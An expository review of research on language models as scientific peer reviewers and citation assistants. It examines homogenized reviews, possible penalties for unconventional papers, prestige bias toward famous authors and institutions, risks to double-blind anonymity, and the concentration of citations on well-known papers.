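The first model adds little repetition, but the second adds much more because the two models can then repeat each other. The figures are uncertain, particularly for model-human pairs, and the problem of list length affects them too. The three models came from different companies, so mixing suppliers wouldn't avoid the increase.

Papers could commonly receive several model-written reviews even if no one plans it. A conference can supply just one model review per paper, but it can't easily stop human reviewers from using models too. If each of three reviewers independently had a 21% chance of submitting a fully generated review, about the share that Pangram found at ICLR 2026, 11% of papers would get at least two such reviews. If the chance were 40%, the share of papers would rise to 35%.

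*Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, a study presented to the American Sociological Association in August 2026, used data from a large computer science conference to simulate panels with different proportions of people and models. As the proportion of models grew, the judgments became more alike and more positive. Papers on applications gained at the expense of foundational and critical work, though the study's abstract doesn't give the size of the shift. The positivity may not last, because the newer versions in Guo's tests were much harsher than the older ones. If foundational work is still disadvantaged when the models are harsh, adjusting their scores won't correct that loss.

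Developers have also tried to build more variety into the reviewing system. *SCHOLARPEER* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that divides a review among several agents, each a language model with its own task. One summarizes the paper, others search the literature and write a short history of the subfield, and another looks for comparisons missing from the paper. Further agents ask skeptical questions about the paper and try to answer them, and then the last agent writes the review.

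To measure variety, Goyal and colleagues ran ScholarPeer three times on each paper and subtracted the average similarity of the three reviews from 1. ScholarPeer scored 0.31. The Gemini model that powers its agents scored 0.23 on its own, and human committees scored 0.43. Two families of models that other researchers had trained on past reviews scored 0.02 or less, so they wrote almost the same review every time.

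ScholarPeer therefore closes about 40% of the gap between a single model and a human committee, for about $1.20 per review. But the score comes from embeddings, so it may partly reflect differences in wording. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) gives the same warning about its own measure of diversity, and adds that more varied reviews aren't necessarily better. Three runs of one system also lack the differences in training found among separate reviewers, even if each run finds different papers.

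Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a system like ScholarPeer might penalize new ideas that don't fit the patterns in its training data or in the papers it finds. ScholarPeer searches only leading conferences and arXiv, to keep out unreliable sources. If a paper builds on work published elsewhere, the search would miss that work every time the system reviewed the paper.

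## Whether model reviewers mark down unconventional papers

Similar reviews alone don't show a bias against unusual work. A low score for an unusual paper doesn't either, because the paper may be weak, and human reviewers might have scored it just as low.

A direct test has to compare two gaps. Suppose people give conventional papers an average of 6 and unusual papers of equal quality 5.5, while a model gives them 5 and 4. The model is harsher on everything, which matters little if a conference accepts a fixed share of papers. But it also takes off a full point for being unusual, where people take off half a point:

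extra penalty = (5 − 4) − (6 − 5.5) = 0.5

To test whether model reviewers mark down unconventional papers, researchers need papers that both people and models have scored, a measure of unusualness that depends on neither, and independent evidence of quality. The papers must also be new to the model, because its scores might otherwise reflect information about how the papers were received. No published study seems to meet all these conditions, but several meet some.

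### What one model picked from a whole conference

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, came closest to a direct test. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, choose the papers for entire conferences. The model read two papers at a time, wrote two sentences on the strengths and weaknesses of each, and picked one. They told it to act as an area chair who could accept only one of the two, and listed novelty first among the things to consider. The three million comparisons for ICLR 2024 cost about $1,350, and each of the 7,158 papers took part in roughly 840 of them.

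They turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of rating competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each paper *i* a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Two equally strong papers each win half the time. A paper stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one stronger by 2 wins 88%. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results and ranks the papers by strength. The highest-ranked papers then fill as many places as the real conference had.

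The papers the model picked had 20.0 citations on average, compared with 19.4 for the papers people accepted and 8.6 for a random selection. This is a good result for the model, since the papers people accepted also had the publicity of appearing at the conference. When the same model wrote ordinary reviews, it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7 out of 10, and the papers it scored highest averaged only 11.4 citations.

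However, the model and the people mostly picked different papers. The model accepted 41% of the papers that people had accepted, and a lottery would have accepted 31%. Zhang and colleagues consider this roughly as good as the agreement between two human committees at NeurIPS, but those committees accepted a smaller share of papers, so they would have agreed less often by chance. Their agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect, compared with only about a seventh for the model and the people at ICLR.

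The model's top picks also came from fewer institutions and had lower topic novelty. Zhang and colleagues measured novelty as the distance from each abstract to the most similar abstract at the same conference. At every conference they examined, this distance was smaller for the model's choices than for people's. This is the most direct evidence that a model reviewer can favor familiar subjects. But the measure shows how crowded a topic was at one conference, so three papers with the same radical idea would score as less novel than a paper on an old problem that nobody else worked on that year.

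Acceptance rates also differed by research area.

| Research area at ICLR 2024 | Accepted by people | Accepted by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | 50% | 12% |
| Optimization | 31% | 12% |
| Societal considerations | 30% | 51% |
| Robotics | 32% | 56% |

Learning theory uses mathematical proofs to study what algorithms can learn from data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini's acceptance rate for learning theory papers may be low because its training data covered practical applications more, or because it couldn't follow the mathematics. If it couldn't, the low rate reflects a lack of ability more than a bias against unusual work.

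The model's weakness in mathematics might even explain the lower topic novelty of the papers it selected. If theory papers tend to lie further from their nearest neighbors than applied papers do, a model that rejects theory will select papers on more familiar topics. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this with their ranking that kept the same mix of research areas as the human selection, but they measured topic novelty only for the unrestricted ranking.

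The best current models can follow advanced mathematics, since they have proved famous conjectures, but it is less clear whether they still undervalue theory. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' scores with people's on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B scored the ICLR 2025 papers 1.8 points higher than people did, and GPT-5.4 scored them half a point lower. The gap also varied by research area, but not in the same way for every model. However, the simulated conference panels presented to the American Sociological Association in 2026 favored applications over foundational work, so undervaluing theory may not be limited to one small model from 2024.

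### Scores for papers that later proved disruptive

Another approach is to compare review scores with what later became of the papers. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, score papers from 2017 to 2023, mostly from machine learning conferences. For a subset, they compared the models' scores and the original human scores with the papers' later citations and disruption index.

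Both people and models gave lower scores to more disruptive papers. The correlation was −0.09 for people and −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, the model with the strongest effect. Even for that model, disruption would account for about 4% of the variation in scores, and choosing the most extreme of nine models exaggerates the contrast with people. The subset was also small. A follow-up experiment on it compared 339 papers for gpt-oss-120b, and a correlation of −0.21 across that many papers has a margin of error of about ±0.1.

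People and models differed more clearly on conventionality, or how usual a paper's combinations of sources are. Models slightly favored conventional papers (a correlation of about 0.05 to 0.15), while people slightly favored unconventional ones (−0.13).

The result for novelty is harder to interpret. Akella and colleagues report weak positive correlations for most models and a negative one for people, which would suggest that the models favored novelty more than people did. But low values on the usual scale for this measure indicate unusual combinations, and they don't say whether they reversed the scale. If they didn't, the models favored less novel papers, which would fit the result for conventionality.

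None of these comparisons adjusts for quality. A paper can score high on the disruption index without being especially good, so reviewers may have had sound reasons for some of the low scores.

The models may also have been trained on evidence of how the papers turned out, since all of the papers, and many later papers that cite them, were public before the models' release. Guo showed how much this can matter in a test of newer commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to all 11 already-decided papers that it labeled as recognized, when about five would have been expected. A later version, Opus 5.5, was given only the titles of decided papers and named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly.

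Memory might therefore explain why gpt-oss-120b's scores correlated more strongly with five-year citations than people's scores did (0.21 against 0.14). It could also explain part of the disruption result, if the papers the model remembered as famous were mostly ones that later authors cite together with earlier work.

### Papers whose wording surprises a model

Language models can also measure how unexpected a paper is without reviewing it. A model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, given the words before it. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities over a whole text of *N* words:

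perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(word | earlier words))

A perplexity of 9 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) gives the example of an abstract on how liquids turn into glass, which proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis. The model had given "distort" a probability of about two in a million at that point.

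They calculated perplexity for the abstracts of more than two million papers, all of which appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization can't have affected the results. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists nominated as surprising had an average perplexity of 13.2, compared with 9.1 for those nominated as unsurprising. Replacing words with synonyms changed an abstract's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, which suggests the measure captures more than unusual phrasing.

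Among 8,005 conference papers, reviewers were less confident about the more surprising ones and used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often. Their scores for these papers also varied more, though this was statistically clear with only two of the four models used to measure surprise. At journals, surprising papers were more common among both the slowest 1% and the fastest 1% of acceptances. In the natural and social sciences, they appeared more often in both the most and the least prestigious journals. In the arts and humanities, the least surprising papers did best.

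More surprising papers, as measured by perplexity, received slightly higher human scores at conferences on average, and 127 award-winning papers had higher average perplexity than 10,639 others. The differences between funders were larger. Papers supported by DARPA, the American military's research agency, tended to be surprising, while those supported by the National Institutes of Health tended not to be. This fits the earlier evidence that novelty is a greater handicap in medical grant applications than in finished papers.

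Zhang and Evans argue that perplexity can help identify transformative work. But most of the papers they studied date from after March 2023, so the evidence consists of awards and end-of-year lists rather than lasting influence. High perplexity can also be a bad sign. Research articles in general had an average perplexity of 9.2, while papers connected with *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 averaged 12.3 and retracted research articles averaged 12.1.

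A model learns in training what scientific papers usually claim. This lets it detect a surprising paper, but it might also lead the model to treat an unlikely claim as a doubtful one and undervalue the paper. Zhang and Evans didn't ask their models to review anything, so their study doesn't show whether this happens. A model can give a sentence a low probability and still analyze its argument correctly. Researchers could test for the bias by checking whether models score high-perplexity papers lower than people do.

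An editor could use perplexity to decide which papers need an extra reviewer. If award-winning papers were twice as likely as others to be in the tenth with the highest perplexity, extra reviews for that tenth would reach about 25 of the 127 award winners at the conferences in the study, along with some 1,050 other papers. Perplexity would be far too imprecise for deciding what to accept, but it could be a reasonable way to allocate reviewers' time. Authors who have a model polish their abstracts might lower the perplexity and lose the extra reviewer.

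### Noticing that a paper is new

A fair reviewer has to notice that an idea is new and then judge whether it is worthwhile. Several studies address only the first step. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that model-assisted reviews at ICLR mentioned originality considerably less than other reviews did, though the difference at NeurIPS was marginal. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of research on automated reviewing, cites a study in which models focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

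Paying less attention to originality doesn't necessarily hurt original papers. Reviewers often bring up originality to complain that a paper lacks it, so not mentioning it may help a routine paper more than it hurts an unusual one. Models also differ in how much attention they pay, and recent Claude models comment on originality far more often than their GPT and Gemini counterparts.

Some models are more generous than people when asked directly whether a paper is new. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”*, built a system around GPT-4.1 that finds related papers, compares them with each contribution the authors claim, and writes an assessment of novelty. On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, its conclusion agreed with a human reviewer's 75.3% of the time, compared with 62.8% for two human reviewers. Its assessment was more positive than the human one in 16.3% of cases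 and more negative in 3.0%.

Most of this performance came from the instructions. Agreement was 24.7% with a simple prompt and rose to 71.5% with instructions to check the authors' claims independently and to separate new concepts from implementation details, as good human reviewers do.

The comparison with people is probably too favorable to the system, because GPT-4.1 also judged whether the assessments agreed, after rewriting the human opinions in a uniform style, and the researchers had used the same 182 papers to design the prompt. Three doctoral students who compared the system's assessments with human ones were less favorable, preferring the system's in 36% of cases and calling 41% a tie. Afzal and colleagues warn that the system might miss a contribution that changes a field's basic assumptions. Their sample could hardly test this, since only one of the 182 papers was accepted for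 an oral presentation, the conference's highest category.

Automated systems differ in how often they judge work to be new. *PRISM* (2026), which compared model reviewers, found that a system called SEA judged the work to be new in 83% of its statements about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for a system called DeepReview. Automated checks may favor a verdict of "novel" because a search that finds nothing similar supports it, whereas a verdict of "not novel" requires a specific earlier paper. A very strange paper should pass such a check easily, but the check doesn't test whether its idea is good.

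The largest test of judgment across fields is *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, in which Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models score 300 papers from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The models' scores for semantic novelty, conceptual innovation and disruptiveness had almost no correlation with the benchmark's values, even when the models could search citation databases. The models were therefore bad at telling which papers were unusual in these ways, but this doesn't show whether they marked such papers down. Without search tools, they tended to score papers too high overall.

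The benchmark's own standard is doubtful too, because citations and journal prestige make up 45% of a paper's total score. A 1998 study in the benchmark, on cooling trapped atoms, gets 79 out of 100 for disruptiveness but only 46 overall, below the average of 53. A model tuned to match these totals would learn to rate this disruptive paper below average.

### Rival schools of thought

An idea can also be unconventional because it belongs to a school of thought that other researchers reject. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, tested whether instructions could make a model take sides between such schools in sociology. In their second, more careful study, GPT-4o mini scored the titles and abstracts of 3,940 articles from five pairs of contrasting schools. Some prompts gave neutral instructions based on Britain's national research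 assessment. Others told the model to believe in one school, or to believe in one and value the other less.

Articles from seven of the ten schools got their lowest average score when the prompt told the model to value their school less. Scores fell most for interpretivist research, which studies the meanings people give to social life, when the prompt told the model to assume that science can measure social facts objectively. In an earlier study with less reliable samples, most pairs of schools got similar scores when the instructions were neutral.

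This shows that a journal could create a bias in ChatGPT, but, as Thelwall and colleagues say, it doesn't show that ChatGPT already has one. Few editors would tell a model to look down on a school of sociology, but a request for "rigorous quantitative evidence" might have a similar, milder effect. Authors would find such a bias hard to detect, because Thelwall and colleagues found no written assessment that gave an article's school as the reason for its low score.

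Evidence that models favour some research fields over others under ordinary instructions is indirect. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) describes earlier findings as "suggestions, but not proof". In one, ChatGPT gave relatively higher scores to theoretical biology than to clinical studies of patients, possibly because the biology papers more openly claimed to be original.

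### Whether models recognize the best papers

A reviewer who can't tell an exceptional paper from a good one may fail unusual work without being biased against it. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested whether models can make this distinction, using 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. They chose 100 papers accepted for oral presentation and matched them by topic with 100 accepted as posters (the ordinary category) and 100 rejected papers. The matching prevents a model's preference for certain subjects from affecting the comparison. The table gives the median scores out of 10.

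| Reviewer | Rejected papers | Posters | Orals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished orals from posters. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored the orals lower than people had, while Gemini scored them higher.

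Some of the difference between people and models comes from how the comparison was designed. The conference used the human scores to choose the orals, so those scores were bound to be high, and a second group of human reviewers would probably have given the papers lower scores too. Each model also gave only one score per paper on a coarse scale, which makes small differences hard to detect. Finally, orals are papers that a committee admired, and they can include very conventional work.

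In their written reviews, models complained more often than people about missing comparisons with standard methods. A paper that poses a new problem may have no standard method to use for comparison, so a reviewer who always asks for one could treat it unfairly. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez did not check whether this happened.

Newer models vary in how well they distinguish outstanding papers from ordinary ones. Guo asked models to estimate where each paper would rank among all submissions, and compared the estimates for award-winning papers that the models didn't recognize with those for ordinary ICLR 2027 submissions. GPT-6.1 Sol put both groups at about the 56th percentile. Claude Opus 5.5 put the award winners at the 51st and the ordinary submissions at the 45th, while Gemini 4 Argon put them at the 77th and the 58th.

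The direct evidence that models penalize unconventional papers more than people do is weak. It comes mainly from one small model's preference for familiar topics and from slight correlations on papers the models may have memorized. The evidence from newer models concerns exceptional papers more than unusual ones, and results differ between companies' models. There isn't good evidence that models are fair either, because hardly anyone has tested current models on unusual and conventional papers of similar quality.

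ICLR 2027 offers a chance to test whether model reviewers mark down unconventional papers. Guo plans to compare models' judgments of up to 1,000 randomly chosen submissions with the conference's decisions, due on December 16, 2026. The models reviewed the papers before anyone knew the decisions, and people have scored the same papers. Adding a measure of each paper's topic novelty to the comparison would show whether models and people treat unfamiliar subjects differently, although independent evidence of the papers' quality would take years to arrive.

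## Whether model reviewers favour famous institutions and authors

Readers of an unusual claim often have to decide how much time to spend on it before they can check it. A well-known author's earlier successes give them a reason to keep reading, but an author from an obscure university has only the paper to persuade them. So prestige bias can hold back outsiders' new ideas, even though it isn't a bias against novelty.

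Reviewers can see who wrote a paper in single-blind review, but not in double-blind review. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared the two systems using 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. It found that people new to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers under single-blind review, after adjusting for each conference's size, age and reputation. The study didn't measure how novel newcomers' papers were, and the idea that they bring fresh perspectives comes from earlier research.

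### How names influence human reviewers

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. Four people reviewed each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names and institutions. Seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a favorable review by 1.63, seeing a top university multiplied them by 1.58, and seeing a top company multiplied them by 2.10. If a paper had a 25% chance of a favorable review from someone who couldn't see the names and institutions, a famous author's name would raise it to 35%, and a top company's name would raise it to 41%.

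However, reviewers had first bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who could see authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions, so the two pairs of reviewers may have differed in more than whether they could see names. *The role of author identities in peer review* also notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

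*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's prominence affects reviewers' recommendations. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A journal editor sent it to reviewers with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or neither. In the main comparison, the invitations named neither author, so the names couldn't affect who agreed to review. Of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's.

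Reviewers also rated the paper's information as newer when they saw Smith's name than when they saw no name, and as less new when they saw Inoua's. An author's name can therefore affect how original a paper seems to reviewers, as well as how good they think it is.

Human reviewers can be very sensitive to fame, but 42 percentage points is not a typical figure. It came from one paper with an extreme contrast between its authors. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were also milder, and among them the novice's disadvantage against an anonymous paper was no longer statistically clear. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) covered a broader range of disciplines and found little sign of status bias.

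### Tests that change only the author

A model can review the same paper hundreds of times without earlier reviews affecting later ones, so researchers can change the named author and keep everything else fixed. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way on 252 papers from ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. The researchers attributed each paper to an invented author at one of eight highly ranked universities, such as MIT and Cambridge, or one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos and Savannah State University.

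They compared two kinds of rating. The stated rating is the whole number that the model considers most likely. The token-level rating averages all the numbers the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities:

token-level rating = Σ *r* × P(*r*)

Suppose a model gives a paper from MIT a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7, and the same paper from Lagos a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7. The stated rating is 6 both times, but the token-level rating, which is the average weighted by these probabilities, is 6.4 for MIT and 6.3 for Lagos.

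The table shows how often one group of universities got the higher rating for the same accepted paper. The remaining comparisons were ties. Vasu and colleagues did not report token-level ratings for the last two models.

| Model | Stated: higher-ranked wins | Stated: lower-ranked wins | Token-level: higher-ranked wins | Token-level: lower-ranked wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 68.6% | 26.6% |
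| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 56.8% | 27.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 49.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | – | – |

All nine models favored the higher-ranked universities. Vasu and colleagues describe the token-level result as a hidden bias that later training masks without removing. These percentages measure how often the bias appears, not how large it is, because even a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. Such a difference has no effect if the software always reports the most likely rating. If it samples a rating from the probabilities, as many chat products do, the difference would appear in average scores over many papers.

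With Gemini as the reviewer, adding a lower-ranked university to an anonymous paper turned 17.5% of acceptances into rejections, and adding a higher-ranked one did so for 10.3%. Every model also gave higher ratings more often to an author with 100 publications at leading venues than to one with none, which would directly hurt newcomers.

The written reviews sometimes gave the affiliation as a reason. One read, "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign". A Gemini review suggested that an author in Lagos might lack resources. Other reviews made allowances for a lesser-known university and scored the paper higher. Several of the lower-ranked universities are in Africa, and the invented author names matched each university's country, so part of the measured preference may reflect nationality more than university rank.

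Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, reduced this problem by comparing universities within the same American state, pairing Harvard with Bridgewater State and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. They had GPT-4o mini assess ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, under 40 invented names, and collected 402,500 responses. A less prestigious university lowered the quality score by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer, both less than one point on a score of 80.

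The effect on decisions was even weaker. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was barely statistically significant, and the change in rejections without review could be due to chance. The 2025 abstract of *Prestige over Merit* had reported a significantly higher risk of rejection for low-prestige affiliations. In the August 2026 revision, Howell and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons and called most of the effects on rejection fragile. One effect that remained after the correction was an additional disadvantage for women at less prestigious universities. But all ten papers had already passed review at *PNAS*, so few were close enough to rejection for a small penalty to change the decision.

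Newer models respond to fame as well. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three Claude and two GPT models on 600 submissions to ICLR 2026. Four of the five gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as famous rather than less established. For Claude Opus 5, the increase was 0.5. The prompt included the famous author's citation count, over 100,000, which is a much stronger hint than a name or a university on a title page.

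### Tests that found no preference

Two studies found no effect of affiliation, but neither is strong evidence that models are fair. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026), Shen, Wang and colleagues asked five small or medium-sized open models to guess the journal-ranking quartile of each of 200 organ transplant papers. They gave each paper no affiliation, a prestigious one (the US National Institutes of Health) or a less prestigious one (the Walter Reed Army Institute). Affiliation had a negligible association with the guesses. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was about 0.10 or less for every model.

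However, the models guessed exactly right only 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Walter Reed is also a well-known medical research institute, so the difference in prestige was small.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review 165 papers from ICLR 2026. Scores for prestigious and obscure affiliations differed by 0.06 points out of 10 for one model and 0.05 for the other. But the models also barely distinguished weak papers from strong ones. When they read only the text, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Such uniform scores show no favouritism, but they also don't help a good paper by an unknown author. The obscure institutions were also invented, so the models had no existing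 reputation to draw on.

According to Howell and colleagues, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) found that models could reliably tell strong economics papers from weak ones, but rated papers higher when they carried the names of prominent men or elite institutions than when they were anonymous.

It is still unclear whether models are more biased than people. Shen and colleagues cite a small test in which a prestigious affiliation raised GPT-3.5's acceptance rate by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points in earlier research on people, but the two figures come from different studies of different material. Howell and colleagues say their own experiment can't answer the question, because no people reviewed the same papers under the same invented names.

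### Concentration without visible names

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini choose papers by comparing them in pairs. Ten institutions supplied 37.2% of its top choices for ICLR 2024, compared with 26.7% of humans' top choices. For ICLR 2023, the figures were 43.8% and 27.0%. They counted each paper under its first author's institution.

The model probably did not receive the names of those institutions. The prompt contained each paper's title, abstract, captions and main text, but had no field for authors. The text may still have contained clues, because the researchers downloaded the papers from OpenReview. Alharbi points out that the public copy of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final version, not the anonymous one that reviewers read. If that was also true of the earlier conferences, an acknowledgment or a link to a laboratory's website could have identified the authors.

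The model may also have favoured work that rich institutions can afford, such as large experiments and careful editing. It favoured applied research over theory, and some applied fields may be more concentrated in a few laboratories. Zhang and colleagues didn't report the concentration for the ranking that kept the same mix of fields as the human selection.

Another possible explanation is that the model had learned from its training data which papers became famous. Both sets of papers were public before GPT-4o mini came out, and the gap between model and human choices was larger for the older conference, which fits this explanation. Two conferences are too few to establish it. The concentration is a concern for outsiders, but it isn't evidence that the model favoured papers because they came from famous institutions.

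### What hiding names can and cannot do

Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations before a model sees a paper. They cite research showing that instructing a model to be fair is less reliable, and an editor can check exactly what text the model receives. Hiding names and affiliations would remove the effect of a stated affiliation, provided the conference did it for every paper. In their experiment, GPT-4o mini was less likely to recommend rejecting a paper with a named author, from any of the four universities, than the same paper without one. Authors who stayed anonymous while others gave their names would therefore be at a disadvantage.

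Evidence from ICLR 2026 suggests that a large gap between institutions would remain even if reviewers couldn't look up authors' names. Zhao and colleagues compared papers that were on arXiv before reviewing began, where reviewers could look up the authors, with papers that weren't. They ranked institutions in ten tiers and averaged the tiers of each paper's authors. From the lowest tier to the highest, ratings rose by about 0.64 points for papers already on arXiv and 0.45 for the others. Visible names might explain the difference of 0.19 points. The remaining gap of 0.45 could reflect better papers, more resources or reviewers' guesses about the authors. When Zhao and colleagues used only the first author's institution, the difference fell from 0.19 to 0.06, which could be due to chance.

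A model may also recognize a paper whose title page has been removed. Without internet access, GPT-4o mini named the real authors for six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study. *PNAS* published the papers after the model's training data ended, but the model had learned about them from preprints and news coverage. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until it could no longer name the authors.

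A paper's topic can also reveal who wrote it. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model a paper's title and abstract with five possible authors from the same field. The model ranked the correct author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 11% for 20 graduate researchers who judged five papers each. The papers were newer than the model's training data, so it must have matched the topic to each candidate's earlier work.

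The threat is smaller than the study's title suggests. A reviewer doesn't normally have a list of five names that includes the author. When Gloire and Mitra used another database to find other candidates whose work was closer to the paper, the model's shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the author 51% of the time. A random shortlist of that length would include the author 56% of the time. The model seems to recognize a research area more than a person's way of thinking, so someone who works alone on an unusual subject would be easier to identify than someone in a crowded field of fifty people.

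When anonymity fails, famous authors gain more than unknown ones, whose names would do little to sway a model's review. Famous authors may also be easier to identify. Tomkins and colleagues cite an older program that identified 40% to 50% of authors overall, but 80% of those with at least 100 earlier papers. A model that can search the web may be able to look up the authors, since 38% of the ICLR 2026 submissions that reached a decision were on arXiv before reviewing began. Turning off web search during review would prevent this, but would also make the model worse at checking for earlier work.

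Even imperfect anonymity can help a newcomer. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the paper did much better with no author's name on it than with Inoua's. But hiding names doesn't help every outsider. In an earlier trial at the *American Economic Review*, which Tomkins and colleagues describe, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Foreign authors and authors outside universities did better when reviewers could see who they were.

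## Whether models steer citations toward the same papers

An unknown author whose paper gets through review still needs other researchers to find and cite it. If those researchers get their references from language models, citations could become concentrated on fewer papers for three reasons. The search tool may show everyone the same papers. The model may favor papers with signs of fame, such as a leading journal or a high citation count. Or it may favor some papers over others even when it is given only titles and abstracts. Using a different search engine would help with the first problem and hiding citation counts would help with the second, but neither would help with the third.

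### References from memory

The earliest tests asked models to suggest references without giving them any literature to search. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) hid the references in papers from four AI conferences and asked GPT-4 to fill each gap. The suggestions suited the context, but they favored highly cited papers more strongly than the original references did. This bias remained after adjusting for year, venue, title length and number of authors, and it also appeared in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

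Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, extended the test to 10,000 papers from many fields, for which GPT-4o produced 274,951 references. GPT-4o again favored highly cited work, but its references were more recent than the human ones, so it wasn't just citing old classics. They also included fewer self-citations.

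Later models also favor highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the real papers they named had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields involved. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because human authors also cite well-known papers more than typical ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed 63,944 citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models fill the gaps. The models' references had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people chose. The difference was largest in sentences that cited a work to support a claim. It was much smaller in sentences that contrasted a work with the author's own, where two models chose less-cited papers than people did.

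Where Liu and colleagues could trace the connection, human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, compared with at most 1.6% for the models. The models' lower rate could help a researcher with no connections in the field, provided their paper is well known enough for a model to recall.

Memory probably explains much of the models' preference for famous papers. A famous paper's title appears in thousands of reference lists in the training data, while the title of a paper with five citations rarely appears. In Liu and colleagues' test, the share of references that matched a real publication record ranged from only 39.5% to 81.9% across models. If a model can't recall an obscure paper correctly, we can't tell whether it would otherwise have chosen to cite it.

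### Papers that a search tool supplies

Today's AI research assistants usually search before they cite, so they can suggest papers that weren't in their training data. Which papers they find depends on how they search. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) compared several systems that write literature surveys. Those that looked for papers similar to the topic found more recent work with few citations, while a system that also used citation counts and current popularity found more influential papers.

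The agent in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) uses a model to write keyword queries for three databases, then a program to follow references up to three steps back from the papers those queries find. Many of the papers found will cite a famous paper, so the search can reach it by many routes, but a new paper that nobody has cited can be found only by a keyword query.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared search-connected models with specialists on eight new research projects. The specialists chose 194 references, and three models from mid-2025 produced 701. Fewer than 6% of the references overlapped. The true overlap was probably higher, because a match counted only if both sides also put the paper in the same category, such as "review" or "recent".

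Many of the models' additions were useful. When Hell and colleagues pooled the specialists' references with those from ChatGPT Deep Research, 36% of the pool were relevant papers the specialists had missed, and only 6% were irrelevant. In the equivalent pool for Gemini, its irrelevant papers made up 31%. About 3% of all the models' references were invented, and 64% had at least one wrong detail. A newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5, made neither mistake when the researchers repeated one project.

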